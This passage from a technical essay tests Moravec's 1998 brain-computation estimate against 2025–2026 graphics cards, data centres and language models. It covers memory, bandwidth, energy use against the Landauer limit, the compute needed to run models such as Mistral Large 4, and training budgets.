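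Many ordinary programs consist largely of steps that must run one after another, so they can't use the card well and run on the main processor. The Dell computer's processor has 16 cores. If each core completed four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles per second, the total would be 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second, or 320,000 MIPS. That is about a 300th of what Moravec forecast, and only about 640 times the speed of the 500-MIPS machines of 1998. On this rough estimate, the general-purpose speed of a home computer has doubled about every three years. Home computers reached 10^14 mainly because they gained a second, much more specialised processor.

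The gap resembles the one between Deep Blue's chess rating and its general-purpose rating, but a graphics card is far more versatile than a chess chip. Programmers can use it for any calculation that applies the same steps to large amounts of data, including edge detection and most of the arithmetic in artificial neural networks. If the rest of the brain's work can be programmed in the same way, the card's arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure, but if some of it needs long sequences of varied instructions, a home computer could still be up to 300 times too slow.

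Supercomputers exceed Moravec's figure whether their speed is measured in instructions or floating-point operations. LineShine has 13.8 million cores running at 1.55 gigahertz, and its peak rating assumes 128 floating-point operations per core in every cycle. Even at one instruction per core per cycle, it would execute 2 × 10^16 instructions per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

### Memory

Moravec gave a date only for speed, but by his estimate a home computer that matched the brain would also need 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes) of memory. If his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS had held, any computer that was fast enough would also have had enough memory.

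The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, and the Dell computer's main memory adds another 32, which leaves the machine short of 100 terabytes by a factor of more than 1,500. Holding 100 terabytes on the cards alone would take 3,125 of them. They would cost more than $20 million at November prices and together have about 3,000 times the arithmetic speed that Moravec thought necessary.

Buying the memory separately would still be far too expensive. 100 terabytes is 800,000 gigabits. In November 2026, a gigabit of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, cost an average of $1.90 according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the recent surge. The total is

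800,000 gigabits × $1.90 ≈ $1.5 million

At the earlier prices, the memory would have cost about $200,000, still a hundred times the inflation-adjusted budget for the whole computer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects prices to keep rising in the first half of 2027, with increases of 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two quarters. Memory for a $1,000 "brain" of Moravec's specification will almost certainly not be available by 2030.

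The ratio did not stay constant because chips' arithmetic speed grew faster than their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and the speed of access to it each doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, about half as often as 32-bit arithmetic speed. Over twenty years at these rates, arithmetic speed would grow about 4,000-fold and memory about 60-fold. Buyers accepted this because, in the main uses of GPUs, a chip can read a number once and use it in many calculations.

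### Bandwidth

The card can read its own memory at 1.79 terabytes per second, according to TechPowerUp. Even if it could hold 100 terabytes, reading them all once would take 56 seconds, whereas Moravec thought one second was about right. A program could save time by reading a synapse's stored strength only when a spike arrived. At Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, it would have to read 10 to 100 terabytes per second, so the card would be too slow by a factor of 6 to 56. The real gap would be larger, because memory chips deliver data in blocks, and a program that needs only one byte still has to read the whole block.

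Solid-state drives would store the data more cheaply. The Dell computer comes with a 2-terabyte drive, and fifty of these would hold all of it. But even if each drive could deliver 10 gigabytes per second, which is fast for such a drive, all fifty in parallel would take 200 seconds to read the data once.

Limited bandwidth also makes the card's arithmetic rating misleading for some tasks. To reach 10^14 operations per second at 32 bits, the card has to perform about 58 operations for every byte it reads. An edge detector can do this easily because it reuses the same few settings. A program that used each synapse's byte for one addition would perform at most 1.8 × 10^12 additions per second, about a 56th of Moravec's figure, and most of the card's cores would be idle.

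Supercomputers have the same problem. TOP500 also publishes results for a test called HPCG, which requires much more data movement than Linpack and is closer to many scientific programs. LineShine leads that ranking too, but at only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one per cent of its Linpack speed. That is still 220 times Moravec's figure, but a home computer whose peak speed only just reaches the figure would fall below it on this kind of work.

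### Servers and data centres

Larger computers come much closer to having the memory, and they also reach some of the higher estimates of the brain's computing power. NVIDIA (2025) describes a server rack, the GB300 NVL72, that links 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each GPU performs 1.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second, has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read it at up to 8 terabytes per second. The whole rack therefore has

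- 72 × 1.5 × 10^16 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second at 4 bits
- 72 × 288 gigabytes ≈ 21 terabytes of memory
- 72 × 8 terabytes per second = 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth

At 16-bit precision the rack is several times slower but still exceeds 10^17 operations per second. Five racks would hold Moravec's 100 terabytes and could read all of it more than 20 times a second, so together they would meet his requirements for speed, memory and bandwidth. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $40,000 per GPU, which puts the GPUs alone at around $15 million. Moravec associated sums of this size with the supercomputers of 1998.

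Epoch AI converts the chips in each of the largest data centres into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an older GPU that performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the two largest sites Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2,120,369 H100s. That is about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. The larger site must account for at least half of this, or about 10^21.

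| Operations per second | Where the number comes from | RTX 5090 card | GB300 NVL72 rack | Largest AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec's figure | yes, at 32 bits | yes | yes |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith: more likely than not to be enough | only at 4 bits | yes | yes |
| 10^17 | top of Carlsmith's plausible range | no | yes | yes |
| 10^21 | about the largest estimates based on dendrites | no | no | just, at 16 bits |

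These are all peak speeds. The chips in a data centre also have to exchange results over a network, which is slower than reading their own memory, so a single program that needed constant communication between all the chips would run well below 10^21.

Moravec's least accurate prediction was that the largest machines would go on serving scientists while AI researchers waited for cheaper ones. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that by November 2026, AI companies were buying so much of the world's computing hardware that only 27 new systems entered the TOP500, the fewest in its history. Moravec's economic argument compared the price of one machine with the cost of employing one person. But a company can copy a trained program, as he knew, and so spread the cost of a very expensive computer over millions of users.

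## Whether semiconductors can match the brain on its energy budget

The RTX 5090, the graphics card that reached Moravec's figure in 2025, draws up to 575 watts. Most estimates of the brain's consumption are between 10 and 20 watts.

Whether a computer can do what a brain does is a separate question from whether it can do so on 20 watts. Moravec's claim was only about the first question, where power matters mainly because of the electricity bill and the cooling. A contributor to *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 online debate, argued that a server using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still be affordable if it performed as well. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running that 20-kilowatt server would cost $3 an hour in electricity. The 20-watt target matters more for a robot that runs on batteries, and for anyone who suspects that brains compute in a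 way that chips can't.

### Operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a computer's speed by its power gives its operations per joule. For Moravec's estimate of the brain, this is

10^14 operations per second ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10^12 operations per joule

The RTX 5090 performs about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per second per watt at 32 bits and 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^12 at 8 bits. The table repeats the comparison for higher estimates of the brain's computing power. The last column gives the electrical power that hardware as efficient as this card would need to match each estimate.

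| Estimate for the brain, operations per second | Brain's operations per joule | Brain's advantage at 32 bits | Brain's advantage at 8 bits | Power needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 27 | 3 to 7 | 70 to 140 watts |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 270 | 30 to 70 | 0.7 to 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 27,000 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 70 to 140 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 270 million | 30 to 70 million | 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts |

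The gap in energy efficiency between brains and chips changes by a factor of ten million depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used, but only by a factor of four to eight depending on the choice of precision. The claim that brains are a million times as efficient as chips therefore rests mostly on an assumption about how much brains compute.

On Moravec's figure, the brain may no longer be more energy-efficient than semiconductors. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra draws up to 1,400 watts, so its 4-bit rating comes to about 10^13 operations per joule, twice the brain's rate in the first row. These are peak ratings for the chip or card alone, and a working computer uses more power. But a brain also depends on a body, which uses roughly 100 watts at rest.

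The physicist Lawrence Krauss was much more pessimistic. He wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capability of the human mind would need over 10 terawatts, a trillion times the brain's power, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, tried to work out what Krauss had assumed about the brain. Sandberg put the average for the world's computers at 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain's computing power. He wrote that assuming a figure for the brain and then calculating an energy cost "will give you any answer you want".

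Krauss may have been closer than Sandberg to the actual rate of progress. He assumed that operations per joule double every three years, and Sandberg corrected this to 1.57 years. Sandberg's example of an efficient chip, the Titan X, performed 6.2 × 10^12 operations per second on 250 watts. At 32-bit precision, the RTX 5090 is about seven times as efficient, which implies a doubling roughly every three years. Lower precision has brought further gains.

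### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of operation, erasing information. To erase a bit, a computer resets it to zero whether it held a zero or a one, so two possible states become one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder that this removes from the computer has to reappear somewhere else, and it does so as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least

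*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg gave 1.6 × 10^22 because he put the energy per bit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. That value is probably a slip, since the formula gives it if one uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm.

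The limit applies to erasing information, and arithmetic doesn't have to erase any. A computer that adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the 8 has lost information, since 6 and 2 would have given the same result. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5. In theory, any program can run in reversible steps with modestly more time and memory. Carlsmith again uses the example of factorising large numbers. A product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so finding them loses no information, however much arithmetic it takes.

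Carlsmith needs two more premises to get from erasures to FLOP/s. The first is that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, or uses at least as much energy as erasing one would. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. If both are true, reproducing the brain's work requires no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The physicist Jess Riedel gave Carlsmith a reason to expect that the brain erases a lot of information. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. Paul Christiano replied, in effect, that this doesn't show how the brain reaches the decision. If evolution had access to reversible operations, brains may have relied on them from the start.

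Carlsmith found it more persuasive that the brain's machinery looks thoroughly irreversible. It is warm, sends chemicals by diffusion, and has to boost its signals above the noise. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, still thought that some nearly reversible processes might play a part. Carlsmith also admitted that this argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. If the point is that neurons waste energy, the energy of erasing one bit is an arbitrary minimum for each operation. Christiano set the minimum at ten molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, which would cap the requirement at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

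The bound is too high to test Moravec's figure, which is 70 million times lower, but it is relevant to the highest estimates. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, so even a perfect conventional computer could perform only about 9 × 10^20 of them per second on 20 watts. The estimate from Beniaguev's seven-layer network, 2 × 10^21, is above that. If each of Hameroff's 10^26 tubulin switches per second erased a bit, the brain would need 300,000 watts, so his theory requires switches that are almost perfectly reversible.

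According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan, he compared this kind of bound to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still thought it was a helpful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. The bound doesn't apply to emulation, because a program may need millions of operations to imitate a molecular event that used almost none of the cell's energy.

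### How far neurons are above the limit

Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 *kT* for each bit they "observe", compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.69 *kT* for erasing one. Carlsmith, who cites the estimate, wasn't sure what counts as observing a bit.

A spike is further from the limit. It uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules at roughly 25 *kT* each, or 6 × 10^10 *kT* in total. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, pointed out that a neuron uses all this machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He expected estimates based on Landauer's principle to be far too high. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel made a similar point about chemical signals that use billions of molecules to convey about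 five bits.

Still, it seems unfair to charge the whole cost of a spike to one bit when the spike reaches thousands of synapses. Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that divides the energy between the two:

- 10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10^-10 joules = 10 watts
- 10^15 synapses × 1 arrival per second × 10^-14 joules = 10 watts

On these numbers, each spike arriving at a synapse uses 2 × 10^-14 joules there, including a share of the energy of the spike itself. That is about seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

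Sandberg's paper contains two other comparisons, which differ by ten orders of magnitude because they define a unit of work differently. Both use the same 20 watts for the brain. The first assumes that every synapse does as much work as a Hodgkin–Huxley simulation of it, at 1.2 million FLOP/s, and puts synapses within a factor of 17 of the limit. (With the correct energy per bit, the factor is about seven.) The second uses a simple model in which a network loses about one bit of information per spike. The brain would then erase only 10^11 bits per second, and its energy use would be about eleven orders of magnitude above the minimum.

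Cells can come much closer to the Landauer limit when they do other jobs. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the limit per step. The high energy use of spikes may therefore be due more to the need to send signals quickly over long distances than to inefficient molecular parts.

### Whether the brain is near a practical optimum

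Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, has argued that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for its size. He argued that a switch using only the Landauer minimum would be too unreliable, so a practical one needs about one electronvolt per bit, or 50 times as much. He also treated a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by the size of a current. The number of particles in a current varies at random, so a precise result requires many of them. He estimated that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. He also argued that wires in both brains and chips must lose energy along their whole length.

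DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed each step. A reliable bit does need a lot of energy to hold its state, but a machine could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Thermodynamics does not require analog multiplication either. A digital 8-bit multiplication could use as little as 0.32 electronvolts, about a 20,000th of Cannell's figure. Moving a bit is also not the same as erasing it, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

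Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, in which switches and wires do lose all this energy, and he agreed that he should have said so more consistently. This is a large concession, because his claim is then about what engineers can build, and a new kind of switch or wire could overturn it.

Steven Byrnes rejected Jacob Cannell's argument about wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, and another critic worked through the example of a real coaxial cable that would break Cannell's supposed minimum. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser of the debate wrote that he had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but had become "much more skeptical". He thought, in what he described as a layman's judgement, that the model behind the wire argument was probably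 invalid.

A commenter on the awards argued that even if every synapse were as efficient as possible, the brain might be using far more synapses than the task needs. Better physics would not solve this problem, which resembles Moravec's objection to counting switching events.

Cannell is partly right, because neurons do face practical limits much tighter than Landauer's. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be about as small as physics allows. Chips have practical limits too, so the distance between the brain and the Landauer limit is a poor guide to how far chips could surpass the brain.

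### How much further silicon can go

Carlsmith estimates that digital computers use between 10^5 and 10^6 times the Landauer minimum for each bit they erase. He says experts expect progress to level off at between 10^3 and 10^5 times the minimum, so efficiency could still improve by anything from almost nothing to a factor of 1,000. At 8 bits, the RTX 5090 would have to become 30 to 70 times more energy-efficient to reach 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, which is within that range. Reaching 10^17 on the same power would take an improvement of 3,000 to 7,000 times, which is beyond it.

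Voltage is one of the main obstacles. The energy needed to charge a wire or a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, so engineers would like to lower the voltage. But at room temperature, the voltage controlling an ordinary transistor has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. If the supply voltage is too low, the transistor leaks current when it should be off.

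Reversible chips could in principle go below the Landauer limit, but they are a long way off. Carlsmith calculates that a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP. A reversible chip would have to be roughly a billion times as efficient as the V100 to perform the same operation for less than that minimum.

Moving data is a more immediate problem than arithmetic. Suppose a program reads one byte each time a spike reaches a synapse, 10^14 times a second. To run on 20 watts, it could use only 0.025 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, even if the arithmetic used no energy. Reading the memory next to an AI chip typically takes a few picojoules per bit, at least a hundred times too much. Supplying the bandwidth would take 56 RTX 5090s, which at full power would draw 32 kilowatts, 1,600 times as much as a brain. The comparison based on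 32-bit arithmetic gave a factor of 27.

In-memory chips reduce this energy use as the brain does, by computing inside the memory. In the analog version, each memory cell stores a number as its electrical conductance. The chip applies an input as a voltage, and the current through the cell is the product of the two. Currents that flow into the same wire add up without further circuitry. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that an analog 8-bit multiplication takes four to eight transistors, while a digital one takes about 3,000. DaemonicSigil's calculation favoured digital multiplication, but it assumed switches at the Landauer limit, and real transistors use far more energy than that. The drawbacks of analog chips are noise and the energy they use to convert signals to and from digital form.

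Sandberg thought special-purpose hardware could cut energy use by a factor of ten to a hundred. One of his examples was an analog chip from 2015 that performed 10^12 operations per joule. Ten years later the RTX 5090, a mass-market digital card, was about as efficient at 8 bits. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip from 2023 that keeps its memory beside its processing circuits, classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable manufacturing technology. But each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so storing Moravec's 100 terabytes would take more than 400,000 of them.

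Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely, simulating neurons that exchange spikes and doing most of their work only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 1.15 billion simulated neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel rated it at 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks, three times the brain's efficiency on Moravec's figure. But simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 75 such systems and about 195 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times the brain's power. Intel says the system can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than real ones, which would reduce the gap to about 500 times for the same amount of simulated activity. However, the simulated neurons are far simpler than the pyramidal cells that Beniaguev's network imitates.

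## What AI systems show about the hardware needed

If a computer well below 10^14 operations per second could do everything a person does, Moravec's figure would be too high. No computer does everything a person does, but AI systems now do a good deal of it, and the amount of computing they use is the closest thing to a direct test. Moravec expected machines to reach human abilities soon after fast enough hardware was available, because he thought slow hardware had held AI back.

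### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster computers. His main evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding had tightened and the number of research groups had grown, so each group bought a cheaper machine instead of a faster one.

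| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990, researchers no longer needed cheaper machines, and the power available to AI programs roughly doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text had relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996, a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

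Many things besides hardware improved in the 1990s, so the timing alone proves little. Chess is better evidence, because sponsors lent chess programmers the largest computers throughout the freeze, and their programs kept getting stronger until Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

### Whose computer sets the pace

Hanson, an economist, asked which researcher's computer was supposed to matter. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer any AI researcher could use, Moravec needed to show how fast that had been. Hanson thought some AI groups before 1990 had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors.

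Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer, and that Connection Machines were much less useful than they looked. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, equal to two of the workstations on his desk.

Moravec accepted that pooling computers could help. Moving the computers from 99 per cent of AI sites to the other 1 per cent would give each of those sites 100 times the power, or about a seven-year lead. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, pooling would still speed up progress, since the remaining sites would have about ten times as much computing power as before.

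Moravec then made a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The total computer budget stays the same, however many researchers share it.

| Researchers | Yearly computing budget for each | Year their computers are fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
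| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model left out the most important part, a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the amount of computing they have. If researchers stayed equally productive however many were added, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

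In the model, giving each researcher a hundred times as much computing power brings AI only six years sooner, and hardware sets only the earliest date AI could arrive. This is a weaker claim than Moravec's original one. AI companies have since bought enormous computers and hired large research staffs at the same time, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

### Knowledge and structure

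Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought progress there depended on computer speed. They chose fields where they thought the obstacle was how much knowledge their programs contained, so evidence from the first group of fields is of little use in judging the second.

Moravec thought these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. Most of what people know is unconscious, he said, and reproducing it takes trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a vast amount of computing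 power, and that larger systems would require gathering much more data. He still believed that computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

Duch, who commented alongside Hanson, was surprised by the emphasis on speed. Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that made enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but little had come of it. He thought speed and the right structure were both necessary, and that the structure was fairly simple for chess, more complex for Go and more complex still for everyday thinking.

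Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, but he estimated that early AI researchers had been trying to match people with computers a hundred million times too slow. This is a good explanation of why early AI failed, but it doesn't show that enough computing would guarantee success. It supports only the half of Duch's claim that Moravec already accepted, that too little computing can guarantee failure.

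Language models have made Hanson's distinction between computing power and knowledge less sharp. They acquire knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, so a company can partly turn computing power into knowledge. But this works only because people had already written the text, and there is no comparable record of what people's hands feel and do when they fold a shirt or repair a pipe.

### What a large language model needs

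Companies do not publish the sizes of their most advanced commercial models, so a worked example has to use a model with publicly released parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The French company Mistral released the parameters of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only a small share of them at a time. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 specialised sub-networks and uses only four of them, plus one shared sub-network, at each step. The article cites the model card's figure of 52 billion active parameters, while Gerke's *Large 4* gives 49 billion.

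A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses a common rule of one multiply-add, or two operations, per parameter per token. He takes 100 tokens as roughly a second's work for a digital mind. With 49 billion active parameters, that gives

2 × 49 billion × 100 tokens per second ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s

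At 100 tokens per second, the model would need about 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a tenth of Moravec's figure and the bottom of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible. That speed is much faster than conversation requires, since 100 tokens are about 75 English words and people speak only two or three words a second. At three tokens per second, the model would need about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. However, many models write out long workings before they answer, and a high speed is useful for those.

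Shiller's rule gives about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s (2 × 405 billion × 100) for Llama-3 405B, an older Meta model that uses all of its parameters for every token. This is slightly below Moravec's estimate. Shiller lists the figure as 8 × 10^14, which would be eight times Moravec's estimate, but this appears to be a slip. Mistral Large 4 has more than twice as many parameters as the Llama model but does about an eighth of the arithmetic.

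The figure of 10^13 leaves out several things, and the most important for a home computer is memory. The computer has to hold the whole model, because any of the sub-networks may be needed for the next token. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the size of a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter as about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral specifies four data-centre GPUs to run it. An RTX 5090 card does arithmetic fast enough, but it would take 20 of them to hold the model. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory could hold a version compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, though nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses. Even so, 610 gigabytes is less than a 160th of the 100 terabytes that Moravec thought a brain needed.

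Producing a token also means reading all the active parameters. At 4 bits each, 52 billion of them take up 26 gigabytes, so 100 tokens per second requires 2.6 terabytes per second, about one and a half times what the RTX 5090 can deliver. Data centres reduce the problem by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for several people's tokens.

Long documents add arithmetic that the two-operations rule ignores. Mistral lets users give the model up to a million tokens at a time, and a standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Consider an invented model with 60 layers, each 8,000 numbers wide. The comparisons take about four operations per layer for each number and each earlier token:

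4 × 60 × 8,000 × 1 million ≈ 2 × 10^12 operations for one new token

The parameters account for only 10^11 FLOP per token. With a full million tokens, this model would need about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to run at 100 tokens per second, twice Moravec's figure. Many designs use kinds of comparison that require less computation, often much less, but a single figure for the computation needed to run a model applies only to fairly short texts.

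A user can also have the model attempt a hard problem many times and keep the best answer. Ten attempts at once would take 10^14 FLOP/s, and a thousand would take 10^16. If the model succeeds only with a thousand attempts, 10^16 FLOP/s is the fair figure to compare with a brain.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Mistral trained its model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, well below its peak, together they ran at 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 380,000 times the speed needed to run the finished model. Moravec was right that training and running would happen on different machines, but he suggested that the training machines would be only 1,000 times faster.

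### Abilities that arrived early and late

Moravec compared growing computing power to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were lowlands that had flooded decades earlier, and by 1998 the water had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century.

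The image is based on an observation from his 1988 book, now known as Moravec's paradox. It was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec argued that this is because natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find reasoning hard because they are bad at it, but they see without effort because a large amount of well-designed neural tissue is devoted to vision.

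Mathematics and software have largely followed the pattern. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to Lautier, by late 2026 Mistral Large 4 could complete 41 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model works on a computer by typing commands. Gerke notes that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of Mistral's in software development, but their sizes are secret, so nobody outside the companies can say how much computing the additional ability takes.

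Robots have made slower progress. Moravec expected them to match a lizard's perception and movement by 2010. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that robots were still much worse than human bodies and that basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort. One of them regularly rode in driverless taxis and found them impressive but still worse than human drivers. In 2026 Shiller thought affordable household robots might soon become common, or might stay rare because of technical and economic obstacles. He expected most digital minds to have no body, partly because minds without bodies need only software.

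Moravec ranked social interaction with locomotion among the abilities hardest for computers to match, but language models can hold long conversations, and in Shiller's median projection the most common digital minds are virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. Talking in text may be much easier than dealing with people face to face, where timing, expression and movement all matter. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which will turn out to be hard.

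Lack of computing power is a poor explanation for the remaining trouble with robots. If Moravec's figure is right, a research laboratory can easily afford enough computing for a whole brain, and its robots can draw power from the wall and use computers in the next room. Perception and movement may need more computing than he allowed, but crude robot hands and slow physical practice are also likely reasons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of an AI chef that has to bake a hundred soufflés one after another to improve its technique, and faster chips wouldn't shorten the baking. Many robots could practise at once and share what they learned, or train in a simulation, but it is difficult to simulate food, cloth and tools accurately. This supports Hanson's and Duch's view that computing speed isn't always the limit.

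The uneven results also mean that success at some tasks doesn't establish how much computing all of them need. EQP's five weeks at 50 MIPS came to about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain does that much computing in a second and a half, yet mathematicians had failed to find the proof in sixty years. This shows only that the proof suited a computer, not that a computer needs less than a brain's power to do everything mathematicians do. Similarly, Mistral Large 4 shows that about 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for the tasks it can do at that speed, which exclude most of what people do with their hands.

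Failures are equally hard to interpret. Mistral's preview version completed 28 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and Lautier reports that three weeks of further training raised this to 41 per cent. The model's size presumably did not change, so 10^13 FLOP/s was probably enough for many of the tasks the preview had failed.

### Training budgets based on the brain

Some forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI will match people. The best-known attempt is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who asked how much computing it would take to train an AI that could do so. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, she estimated the brain's computing power at 10^15 FLOP/s by counting spikes at synapses, and raised this to 10^16 in several calculations as a safety margin.

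She then considered how long the training might have to last. Her lowest estimate treats a human life as the training run. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

Other estimates were based on how much data artificial networks of various sizes need. The highest was based on the total computing done by animal brains over evolutionary history. Her estimates ranged from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOPs, so the computing needed for training was far more uncertain than the brain's computing power.

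The bottom of that range now looks too low. At 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, Mistral's training computer would perform about 10^25 FLOPs in a month, ten times the lowest estimate, yet the model trained on it cannot do everything a person can. Perhaps brains do more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or perhaps current training methods get much less out of each operation than a child's brain does. We can't tell which from this result, and it provides almost no evidence about the higher estimates.

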